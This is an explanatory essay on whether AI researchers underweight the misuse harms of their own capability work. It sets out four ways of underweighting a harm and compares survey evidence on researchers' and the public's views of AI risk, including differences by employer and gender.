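# Do AI researchers underweight the harms of their own capability work?

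## What does it mean to underweight a harm, and how could it be detected?

People who develop a technology often have reasons to think well of it. They enjoy the work, and their income and reputation may depend on it. Outsiders therefore suspect them of playing down the damage the technology could do in the wrong hands. Nuclear engineers and geneticists have faced this suspicion, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers face it now. The suspicion is hard to test because "playing down" a harm can mean several things, and because nobody knows the true size of most harms from AI, so there is nothing to check a researcher's judgement against.

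### Capability work, misuse and dual use

Capability work is research or engineering that enables AI systems to do more or to do the same things more cheaply. Examples include training a larger model and finding a method that halves the computing bill. Misuse is when someone other than the makers of a system or finding deliberately uses it to cause harm. A fraudster who writes scam letters with a chatbot is misusing it, but a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice causes harm without being misused.

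Much capability work is dual-use: the same result can serve good ends and bad ones. In software security, for example, attackers break in through flaws in programs, and defenders try to find and repair those flaws first. In its November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI said its new model finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes for them. A criminal with the same model could look for the same flaws. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged the general problem in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, writing that abilities useful to defenders can also enable malicious actors. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small number of approved customers, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

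According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), AI had no standard definition of "dual use" at the time. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the meaning in export law, goods with both civil and military applications, from the meaning in biology, research that promises high benefit and carries a high risk of harm. Under the export-law definition, an encryption chip that an army buys is dual-use even if nobody does anything wrong with it. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of researchers who work on language software, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of things that their makers built without harmful intent. This definition excludes accidental side effects and tools whose main purpose is harmful. It fits the suspicion about AI researchers best, because they are suspected of underweighting the harm that others do with well-meant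 work.

Researchers may be unable to avoid work that could be misused. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and influential report, compares AI with human intelligence, which can also serve any purpose its owner has, and points out that many tasks worth automating are themselves dual-use. So the potential for misuse tells us little about a researcher's judgement. To assess that, we need to know how the researcher dealt with the possibility.

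### Four ways to underweight a harm

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. They use "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what existing technologies already pose. In the simplest case one can multiply. If p is the probability of the added harm, S its severity and B the benefit of going ahead, a researcher who weighs everything fairly goes ahead when B is larger than p × S. (Many people would want a wider margin of safety where S is a catastrophe.)

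Suppose a researcher, Ruth, has built a tool that finds flaws in software and wants to put it online for anyone to download. The tool would save defenders $6 million. But on the best available evidence, there is a 2% chance that criminals will use it for an attack they could not otherwise have carried out, causing $500 million in damage. The expected harm is 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million. That is $4 million more than the benefit, so on these numbers Ruth should not release the tool to everyone. She could underweight the harm in four ways.

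| | Probability in Ruth's mind | Severity in Ruth's mind | Weight on each dollar of harm | Harm as she counts it | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair judgement | 2% | $500m | 1 | $10m | −$4m |
| Overlooking | none | none | none | $0 | +$6m |
| Underestimating | 0.5% | $500m | 1 | $2.5m | +$3.5m |
| Discounting | 2% | $500m | 0.3 | $3m | +$3m |
| Withholding | 2% | $500m | 1 | $10m | −$4m, but she tells nobody |

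Ruth overlooks the harm if she never thinks of criminals at all. She underestimates it if she thinks of them but judges the attack less likely or less severe than the evidence warrants, perhaps because she assumes that criminals lack the skill to run her tool. She discounts it if her figures are right but she gives them little weight. Because the victims are strangers and her paper is due on Friday, she might count each dollar of damage to them as 30 cents. Any weight below 60 cents would lead her to release the tool, since 0.6 × $10 million equals the $6 million benefit.

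Withholding concerns what Ruth tells other people, so she can do it even when her own decision is sound. Suppose she judges the risk correctly and lends the tool only to a few security teams she trusts, but then publishes a paper on the method without mentioning misuse. Another laboratory reads the paper and, without her assessment of the risk, builds its own version and posts it online.

A paper that doesn't mention misuse could come from a researcher who overlooked the harm, underestimated it, discounted it or chose not to disclose it, or from one whose work carries no serious risk. To tell these cases apart, someone has to ask the researcher what she thought could happen, how likely she thought it was and why she went ahead, and she has to answer honestly. This matters because the remedies differ. A checklist may help a researcher who never considered that criminals could use her tool,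 but it will do little for one who considered it and released the tool anyway.

Researchers do sometimes overlook the harms their work could cause. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American firm, uses machine learning to search for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to speak about how others might misuse such technology. "The thought had never previously struck us," the firm's head and three co-authors wrote in a 2022 article, reproduced in Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Even the firm's projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not prompted it. The team then reversed the software's scoring so that it sought predicted toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. According to *Assessing emerging technologies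 from an arms control perspective*, a report on the conference, an invitation often prompts speakers to consider before the event how their own research could be misused.

The company's experience is good evidence that it overlooked a harm, but poor evidence of how large that harm was. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* stresses that nobody made or tested the molecules. The exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the software. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", noting that the world already has enough of them. That is an argument about marginal risk, and informed people can disagree about it. Ekins and co-authors left some technical details unpublished but told readers about the danger, so this was not withholding in the sense used for Ruth.

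### Incentive, enthusiasm and who joins

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of how wanting one result can lead people to overlook others. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) attributes many of the unforeseen effects of deliberate acts to ignorance and ordinary error. It adds a further cause, the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which a person cares so much about the intended result that they don't consider other results. Merton thought that people with a lot at stake sometimes calculate with particular care, but that strong concern also breeds emotional bias, which interferes with the calculation. He argued for this effect but did not measure how often it occurs.

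"Interest" in this sense covers both incentive and enthusiasm, which a test has to separate. An incentive is something a researcher gains by going ahead, such as pay, shares in a company, a publication or standing among colleagues. Enthusiasm is a positive feeling towards the technology, whether or not one gains by it. An engineer who is bored by the work but holds valuable stock options has an incentive without enthusiasm, while a retired programmer who improves Ruth's tool at weekends, unpaid and under a false name, is enthusiastic with hardly any incentive. Working researchers usually have both, so it is hard to tell which is influencing them. The distinction matters in practice because a rule against owning shares would not change how much researchers enjoy the work.

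A difference between researchers and other people may also be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who joins the field rather than from how the work changes them. Suppose 50 of 100 graduates put the chance of some AI disaster at 2% and the other 50 put it at 10%. If 40 from the first group and 10 from the second take jobs in capability work, the average estimate among those who join is (40 × 2% + 10 × 10%) ÷ 50, or 3.6%, compared with 8.4% among those who don't. A survey would find this gap even though nobody had changed their mind. Selection can also raise the average among researchers, since some people enter the field because they think AI is dangerous and want to make it safer.

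A finding that incentive or enthusiasm "predicts" low estimates of risk shows only a correlation, meaning that knowing someone's incentive or enthusiasm improves a guess about their estimate. Owning shares in an AI company might lower a person's estimate of the danger. But people who see little danger may also be readier to accept shares, and long experience with the technology might lead both to owning shares and to a better-informed, lower estimate. Establishing the cause requires a stronger study design, such as measuring the same people before and after they join a company, or assigning shares at random.

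### The missing benchmark

Even if the cause were proven, we could not say that Ruth underestimates a harm without knowing the right estimate. Bengio and colleagues conclude that, for most risks, systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited.

Harms from AI are hard to count for several reasons. Victims of AI-assisted fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and most of the evidence on harm from fake images and voices comes from databases of reported incidents, which cannot show how many cases go unreported. Direct measurement is possible but uncommon. In one survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. A rise in recorded cyberattacks may reflect help from AI or merely better detection. AI developers hold much of the relevant information and have incentives to keep it to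 themselves, and harms that have not happened yet cannot be counted.

When surveys find that researchers see less risk in AI than the public does, the gap does not show who is wrong. Suppose researchers put the chance of some harm at 2% and the public puts it at 10%. If the true figure is 1%, both groups overestimate the danger, the public more so, and if it is 20%, both underestimate it.

Without a benchmark, a simple charge of underestimating a harm cannot be established. Overlooking is easier to establish, because one can ask researchers whether they ever considered the harm, and need only show that it was worth considering. Withholding can be detected by comparing what researchers believe in private with what they publish, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Whether researchers discount a harm too heavily depends on how much weight they owe to strangers, which is an ethical question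 that even perfect data could not settle.

### What kinds of evidence can still help

Comparisons between groups, such as researchers and the public, are the most common kind of evidence and the easiest to collect. They show that the groups differ and by how much, but not which group is mistaken or whether selection produced the difference. The groups may also have different things in mind when they answer a question about "AI".

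Comparisons within the profession work somewhat better. If company and university researchers know roughly the same facts but still judge the harms differently, ignorance is a less likely explanation and incentives are a more likely one. The difference may still reflect selection, because people choose their employers. These comparisons also can't detect a bias shared by the whole profession, since everyone would give similar answers.

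Randomised experiments avoid selection effects. An experimenter gives everybody the same evidence about a technology, then randomly assigns half of them to gain from it, or to read something that makes them like it. The groups are alike on average, so if their risk estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the stake or the liking caused the difference. The experimenter doesn't need a benchmark for the true risk, because a chance to make money doesn't justify a different estimate from the same evidence. However, the experiment can't show which group's estimate is more accurate. It is also far from real life. A student who might win ten dollars is in a very different position from an engineer whose shares could pay for a house, and nobody can assign careers at random.

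Later outcomes are the closest thing to the missing benchmark, because one can compare them with what researchers expected. But a single case is weak evidence about a small probability. If the chance of an attack with Ruth's tool over a decade is 2%, a decade without one is 98% likely, and if the chance is 10%, it is still 90% likely. With 100 similar tools the comparison becomes useful, since one would expect about two attacks if the chance is 2% for each tool and about ten if it is 10%.

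Outcomes also depend on precautions. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied a programme that gave a few large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds software flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. Attackers do not seem to have profited, since the share of flaws that they exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, and the number they exploited did not change. A prediction of a wave of attacks on the newly disclosed flaws would therefore have been too pessimistic. The result is much weaker evidence about what criminals would have done if they had had the model, because the restricted release was meant to keep it to selected firms. As Merton's paper also explains, a public prediction can change people's behaviour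 and so prevent what it foretold. A warning that worked may therefore look like a false alarm afterwards.

A change in rules can serve as a before-and-after test. Suppose a conference starts to require an impact statement, a passage in each paper on the work's possible effects on society. If authors who never mentioned misuse now describe it in detail, there was probably something to say about it before the rule as well. Comparing the results with those of a similar conference that kept its old rules makes the test stronger, because it shows what would have changed anyway as public concern about AI grew. But such a test most easily measures what authors write, and an author can add a thoughtful paragraph about criminal misuse without changing the tool they release.

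## Do AI researchers see less risk in AI than the public does?

AI researchers expect more good from AI than the public does, and they judge it more favourably overall. But they don't seem less worried about misuse. In polls about deliberate harm by criminals, researchers express about as much concern as the public, and sometimes more.

A favourable view of AI can come from a low estimate of its harms or a high estimate of its benefits. Ruth might go ahead with her flaw-finding tool because she puts the expected harm, p × S, too low, or because she expects a larger benefit, B. Only in the first case would she be underweighting harm. A question such as "Will AI be good for society?" combines the two, so surveys that ask about harms and benefits separately are more useful.

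### Overall judgements

Four recent surveys allow a comparison of researchers' and the public's overall judgements of AI. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed American adults and American AI experts for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. They found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024. About 7.6% responded, and the team analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. They took the public's views from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics.

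The most recently published comparison is *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026). In 2025, Loakman and Lin recruited academics, industry professionals and members of the public through mailing lists, social media and a website where people answer each other's surveys. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports results from a standing panel that answers new questions every month. The panel's experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

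| Survey | Experts | Public | Opinion | Experts who hold it | Public who hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,013 in the US, 2024 | 5,410 in the US, 2024 | AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, 2026 | Public panel, 2026 | AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 42% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 in 92 countries, 2024 | UK adults, 2023 | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
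| Loakman and Lin | 76, mostly in Europe, 2025 | 212, mostly in Europe, 2025 | AI's present effect on society is negative | 46% | 83% |

The experts gave the more favourable answer every time, but the size of the gap varied. The two American surveys asked almost the same question and got almost the same answer from experts. Yet 17% of the public had a positive view in one, a gap of 39 points, and 42% did in the other, a gap of about 15. Public opinion may have become more positive between 2024 and 2026. But the institute's public panel also consists largely of people who had taken part in earlier research, and they may be unusually interested in the subject.

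Researchers' answers vary just as much. Only 9% of those who replied to O'Donovan and colleagues thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 46% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners saw its present effect as negative and 51% expected a negative effect in the long run. Loakman and Lin recruited their 76 respondents informally, so their sample is a poor guide to the whole profession. Still, it is striking that so many people who build or study AI think it is bad for society. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of them stay in the field to steer it in a better direction, which would make researchers as a group more concerned about AI.

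### Specific harms

The gap narrows, and sometimes disappears, when people are asked about particular harms. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible negative effects taken from the British public survey. Both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Beyond those, the public was more bothered by worsening customer service, and researchers by a decline in social contact. The two groups disagreed about AI's benefits. Less than 1% of researchers thought that AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public.

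The American results are similar. McClain and colleagues found that 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Experts were much less concerned than the public about job losses (25% against 56%) and about people losing touch with one another (37% against 57%). So researchers see some harms as less serious than the public does, but the suspicion is about misuse, and these harms are mostly side effects of ordinary use.

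O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. The 3,718 answers varied widely. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. The team labelled the second category "misuse", but it covers more than deliberate harm. Some answers in it may also belong under malicious use, such as one that describes AI as a powerful tool that could end up "in the wrong hands".

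These answers are good evidence that researchers have thought of misuse, but weaker evidence that they have thought about it carefully. Karanam, who read and classified the answers for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that few respondents who mentioned misuse gave a specific case. Many left it unclear who would do what to whom. A software researcher who worries about "bad actors" in general may still have no idea how someone could turn her latest program into a weapon, just as the drug designers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals once had no idea how someone could do this with theirs.

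Averages can also hide people who see both great dangers and great benefits. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. They used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
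| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent. If the sceptics see high risks and low benefits, as their label suggests, then 50.4% of scientists and 46.5% of the public see high risks (the sceptical and ambivalent groups combined). Many more scientists than members of the public see high benefits, at 61.5% and 25.6% (the positive and ambivalent groups combined). On that reading, scientists and the public differ little in how many see high risks but greatly in how many see high benefits.

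### Ratings of 71 scenarios

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison, and its results look worse for the researchers. It uses the psychometric method, which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and other psychologists developed in the 1970s. Respondents rate each hazard on simple scales, for instance from "low risk" to "high risk", rather than estimating deaths or probabilities. The investigators then look for patterns, such as whether people who see more risk in a technology also see less use in it.

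The team wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, from carrying out medical diagnoses to destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, for likelihood, risk, usefulness and overall value (how positive or negative the development would be). The team contacted about 450 AI researchers and kept answers from 119, of whom 77 were in Germany. A survey company recruited 1,100 members of the German public. Participants used a six-point scale, which the team converted to a range of −100% to +100%, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

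| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Risk | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Benefit | 15.3% | −5.2% |
| Overall value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

Experts saw less risk than the public on average, by 15.4 points, which is somewhat less than half a step on the six-point scale. The gap in perceived benefit was somewhat larger, at 20.5 points. Even the experts' overall verdict was slightly negative.

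The average risk rating depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, many of which describe ordinary uses of AI. Experts rated AI that flies aircraft (−13.0% against 37.0%) and AI that decides on medical treatments (12.8% against 45.9%) as much less risky than the public did. They saw less risk than the public in 54 of the 71 scenarios. The 17 in which they saw more risk include AI that determines warfare, watches people's behaviour in public, controls which messages people receive and favours certain groups. Several of these involve someone using AI against other people.

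Criminal misuse is one of the 17. Experts rated its risk at 77.8% and the public at 68.4%, the highest risk rating either group gave any scenario. Experts also rated it the most likely of all 71 scenarios, at 90.5%, compared with 67.7% among the public. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so the nine-point gap in risk could easily be due to chance. But the ratings are not evidence that experts take criminal misuse less seriously than the public does.

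The risk question was about danger "for yourself personally". The team also asked about harm to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they closely tracked the answers about personal risk. A researcher with a secure job and a good grasp of technology may reasonably feel safer than the average person, which would lower her risk rating even if she doesn't underestimate what AI could do to others.

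### How much weight do experts give to risk?

Brauner and colleagues also claim that experts give less weight to risk when they form an overall view of AI. To test this they ran a regression, a calculation that finds how strongly each of several ratings predicts another. Here it predicts a person's overall verdict on AI from the risk and the benefit that the person sees:

- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
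- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If two experts see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk ten points higher, the regression predicts that her overall verdict will be about 2 points lower. For two members of the public who differ in the same way, the predicted difference is 3.6 points. The regression weight of benefit is 3.19 times that of risk for experts and 1.95 times for the public.

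This looks like discounting, but the result depends on the method of analysis. In an appendix, the team repeated the regression with scenarios in place of people, to test whether each group judged the scenarios it considered riskier less favorably. Experts marked down risky uses of AI about as much as the public did (the weights of risk were −0.483 and −0.504), though benefit still counted for a little more among experts. An expert's general level of worry, however, predicts her general opinion of AI less well than it does for a member of the public. Since researchers decide about particular systems and not about AI as a whole, the analysis by scenario seems more relevant to their decisions, and it gives little sign of discounting.

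The experts' verdict is 15.7 points more favourable than the public's, and the regression can also be used to estimate how much of that gap comes from seeing less risk and how much from seeing more benefit. With the experts' weights, the difference in perceived risk accounts for 0.195 × 15.4, or 3.0 points, and the difference in perceived benefit for 0.623 × 20.5, or 12.8 points. Benefit makes up about 80% of the two combined. With the public's weights, the figures are 5.6 and 14.4 points, and benefit makes up about 70%. This is only a correlation, and people who already like AI may rate it as more useful. Even so, both calculations suggest that researchers differ from the public mainly in how much good they expect.

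Experts were also less inclined to treat risk and benefit as opposites. Among the public, people who saw more risk usually saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.639, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship. Among experts the correlation was −0.295. This fits the large ambivalent group that Bao, Calice and Brossard found. It also counts somewhat against the idea that researchers rely more than other people on a general good feeling about AI when they judge it, because such a feeling would push the two ratings further apart. But here too the difference nearly disappears when the correlations are calculated across scenarios instead of people, at −0.534 and −0.524.

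### Extinction and other catastrophes

Some researchers think that AI could do far worse than help criminals. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, they asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports the researchers' answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a later study that put the same question to AI models. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority who gave very large figures. Even without the most extreme tenth of answers, the estimates ran from 0% to 70%.

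People who put a 5% chance on the end of humanity see some danger in AI, but some researchers question how seriously to take that number. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the question did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

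Only 3% of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is compatible with Grace's result because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless see their result as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. At the least, how alarmed researchers appear depends on whether they are asked to name their greatest worry or to estimate a probability.

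Grace's team surveyed only researchers, so their figures cannot show whether the public would give a higher or lower estimate. A more demanding comparison is with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about the near future, and no obvious reason to protect the AI field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and superforecasters spend four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. These figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and disease. Kauk reports that the two groups' estimates for AI alone still differed by roughly a factor of ten.

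Superforecasters were also more optimistic than experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of April and May 2026. Nearly 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. About half of the superforecasters thought that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public.

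Experts were more worried than superforecasters, who are well-informed outsiders, and this is some evidence that experts don't generally play down the dangers of their field. It is weaker evidence about the people who build AI systems, because many of the experts in the 2022 tournament study threats to humanity for a living, and people who choose that career probably found the threats worrying to begin with. Superforecasters' success with events a few months ahead also doesn't guarantee that they are right about 2100.

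The same problem affects *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the five risks with the highest expected severity.

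These numbers are high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure that high, but the experts are clearly far from complacent. However, people willing to rate AI risks over three rounds are likely to be more interested in those risks than the average AI researcher.

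### Who answered, and what they answered about

Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. About 8% of the scientists Bao, Calice and Brossard contacted took part, as did roughly 14% of those Grace's team invited. People who reply may differ from those who don't, which could bias the results in either direction. Dietterich, a critic of extinction scenarios, refused to take part in Grace's survey, which would tend to raise its estimates. In a survey about responsibility, researchers who find such questions tiresome may be less likely to respond.

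Non-response bias could explain the whole gap between researchers and the British public, but that seems unlikely. Of the researchers who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 9% thought that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. For the share among all invited researchers to reach 28%, about 30% of the non-respondents would have to hold that view, more than three times the share among respondents. But the differences between groups on particular harms are often only a few points, and a modest bias could reverse them.

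The groups differ in gender and age as well as in knowledge of AI. In Brauner and colleagues' study, 93 of the 119 experts were men and the experts' median age was 36.5, whereas the public sample had slightly more women than men and a median age of 51. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of male experts expected AI to be good for the United States, but only 36% of female experts did. If the experts had been half men and half women, about 50% would have expected this, still far above the public's 17%, so the predominance of men explains only a small part of the overall gap.

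Differences between countries are harder to rule out. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from around the world with the British public, though they found no substantial differences when they looked at British researchers separately. McClain and colleagues surveyed both groups in the United States and also found a large gap in expected benefits but similar worries about false information and bias. Because the pattern appears in both surveys, the choice of country is less likely to explain it.

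A more serious limitation is that the surveys count many people who do no capability work as AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists who study AI, and McClain and colleagues drew on conferences about business, policy and ethics. If such people worry more about misuse than engineers do, the surveys make people who build AI look more concerned than they are.

The survey questions are also about AI in general. Two thirds of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought that the makers of an AI system should be responsible for what it does once people use it, but a researcher can agree with that without examining any particular system. Ruth could say that criminals are her greatest worry about AI and still never consider what they might do with her own tool.

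## Does a researcher's employer or closeness to the technology change the risk they see?

Researchers at companies trust the AI industry more than university researchers do, but the two groups rate specific harms similarly. People who work closest to the most advanced systems may see more danger in some respects than academics do.

Company researchers usually have more to gain from capability work than professors do, since their salary and shares depend on the product. If incentives affect how researchers judge risk, company researchers should report smaller harms than professors. The comparison is rough because professors also gain from publishing and winning grants. A gap could also arise if people who see less risk are more likely to take company jobs.

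### Trust in companies

The clearest split by employer comes from the American survey by McClain and colleagues. In it, 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups differed much less about government, with 56% of university experts and 48% of company experts doubting that it would regulate AI effectively.

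Company researchers may know of precautions that outsiders can't see. They may also be protecting a good opinion of their employer, or people who distrust companies may simply not join them. The survey can't separate these explanations. Even so, 39% is a large share to doubt their own industry. One company expert told McClain and colleagues that companies have "a ton of responsibility" but that this responsibility counts for less when they decide what to pursue and how quickly to release it. This insider is describing discounting, though it is only one person's opinion.

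An older survey found no such split. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. They answered in autumn 2019 and made up 17% of those contacted. They were asked how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Industry researchers gave seven of the ten technology companies a lower average score than academics did, including Google (1.25 against 1.40), Amazon (0.63 against 0.92) and OpenAI (1.21 against 1.55). Only 19 to 38 industry researchers rated each company, so these gaps could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that industry researchers trust the companies more than academics do.

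The difference in wording may explain the conflict. An engineer at Google may trust Google and distrust Amazon, and she may think of her own employer when asked about "U.S. companies." Or the split may have developed between 2019 and 2024, as AI became a much bigger business.

### Ratings of particular harms

Trust in companies is only indirectly related to misuse, where someone other than the company does the harm. O'Donovan and colleagues expected employers to influence what researchers worry about, and they found a few differences. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In their written answers, they mentioned hype more often than university researchers did (7% against 4%) and the environment less often (0% against 2%). The team doesn't report a difference for malicious use, the most common worry overall.

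In the survey, 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics said AI companies should need a creator's explicit permission before training models on text or images. Such a rule could cost the companies a great deal, so one would expect a wider gap if incentives strongly influenced survey answers.

On some issues, industry researchers showed more concern than academics. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully, from 0 (not important) to 3 (very important). Industry researchers gave eight of them a higher average rating than academics did, including cyberattacks (2.50 versus 2.32), surveillance (2.67 versus 2.47) and data privacy (2.71 versus 2.50). With 13 comparisons, chance could produce one or two gaps of this size. Still, cyberattacks and surveillance are issues on which we would expect company researchers to show less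 concern. Both groups rated cyberattacks below the American public's 2.59, so researchers did seem slightly less concerned than the public on this issue.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their conference sample may underrepresent product-focused researchers in industry. Company scientists who publish papers may have more in common with professors than with colleagues who must ship products on a deadline.

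In a smaller survey, industry professionals agreed slightly more than academics that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Incentives would predict this difference, but the evidence for it is weak. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he had emailed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry professionals averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and with only 18 people in the industry group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

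### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists

Experts' views of risk differed more clearly by employer in two older fields. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology with 262 members of the public. Toxicologists saw less danger in chemicals than the public did, and those in industry saw less than those in universities and government. The toxicologists also disagreed sharply about whether animal tests predict a chemical's effects on people. When the evidence allows that much disagreement, an expert can lean towards her employer's view without contradicting any established fact, and the evidence on AI misuse allows at least as much.

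Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 American scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw greater nuclear risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Within the same field of research, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those in federal organisations, private laboratories and business consulting. Federal scientists had no shareholders to please, but the federal government was responsible for disposing of the waste, so loyalty to an institution's project may matter as well as money.

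Neither study followed scientists as they changed jobs, so the pattern could reflect who takes which job rather than how the job changes their views. The studies do show that experts with similar training can view a hazard differently by employer. The AI surveys mostly haven't found such a difference over particular harms, perhaps because their questions are about AI in general and rarely about a product the respondent's employer sells.

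### The gap between men and women

Gender often predicts AI experts' answers better than their employer does. The table compares the two gaps on four questions. A plus sign means that company researchers (middle column) or men (last column) gave the higher answer.

| Question | Company minus university | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues: will AI be good for the US? | +8 points | +27 points |
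| McClain and colleagues: do you want more control over AI in your life? | −11 points | −13 points |
| Zhang and colleagues: how important is it to manage 13 issues? (0 to 3) | +0.05 | −0.28 |
| Zhang and colleagues: should AI safety research have more priority? (−2 to 2) | −0.01 | −0.48 |

The figures from Zhang and colleagues come from regressions that control for gender, employer and country, so the gender gap, for example, is the difference between men and women with the same type of employer. (The group compared with men also includes people who gave another gender.) The employer gaps in these regressions are close to zero, while the gender gaps are larger.

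McClain and colleagues made no such adjustment, so part of their employer gap could be a gender gap if men make up a larger share of researchers at companies than at universities. Only a large difference in those shares would explain the whole gap. Suppose men are 27 points more likely than women to expect good from AI, whoever employs them. The share of men would then have to be about 30 points higher at companies (90% versus 60%, for example) to produce the 8-point gap, because 0.30 × 27 is about 8.

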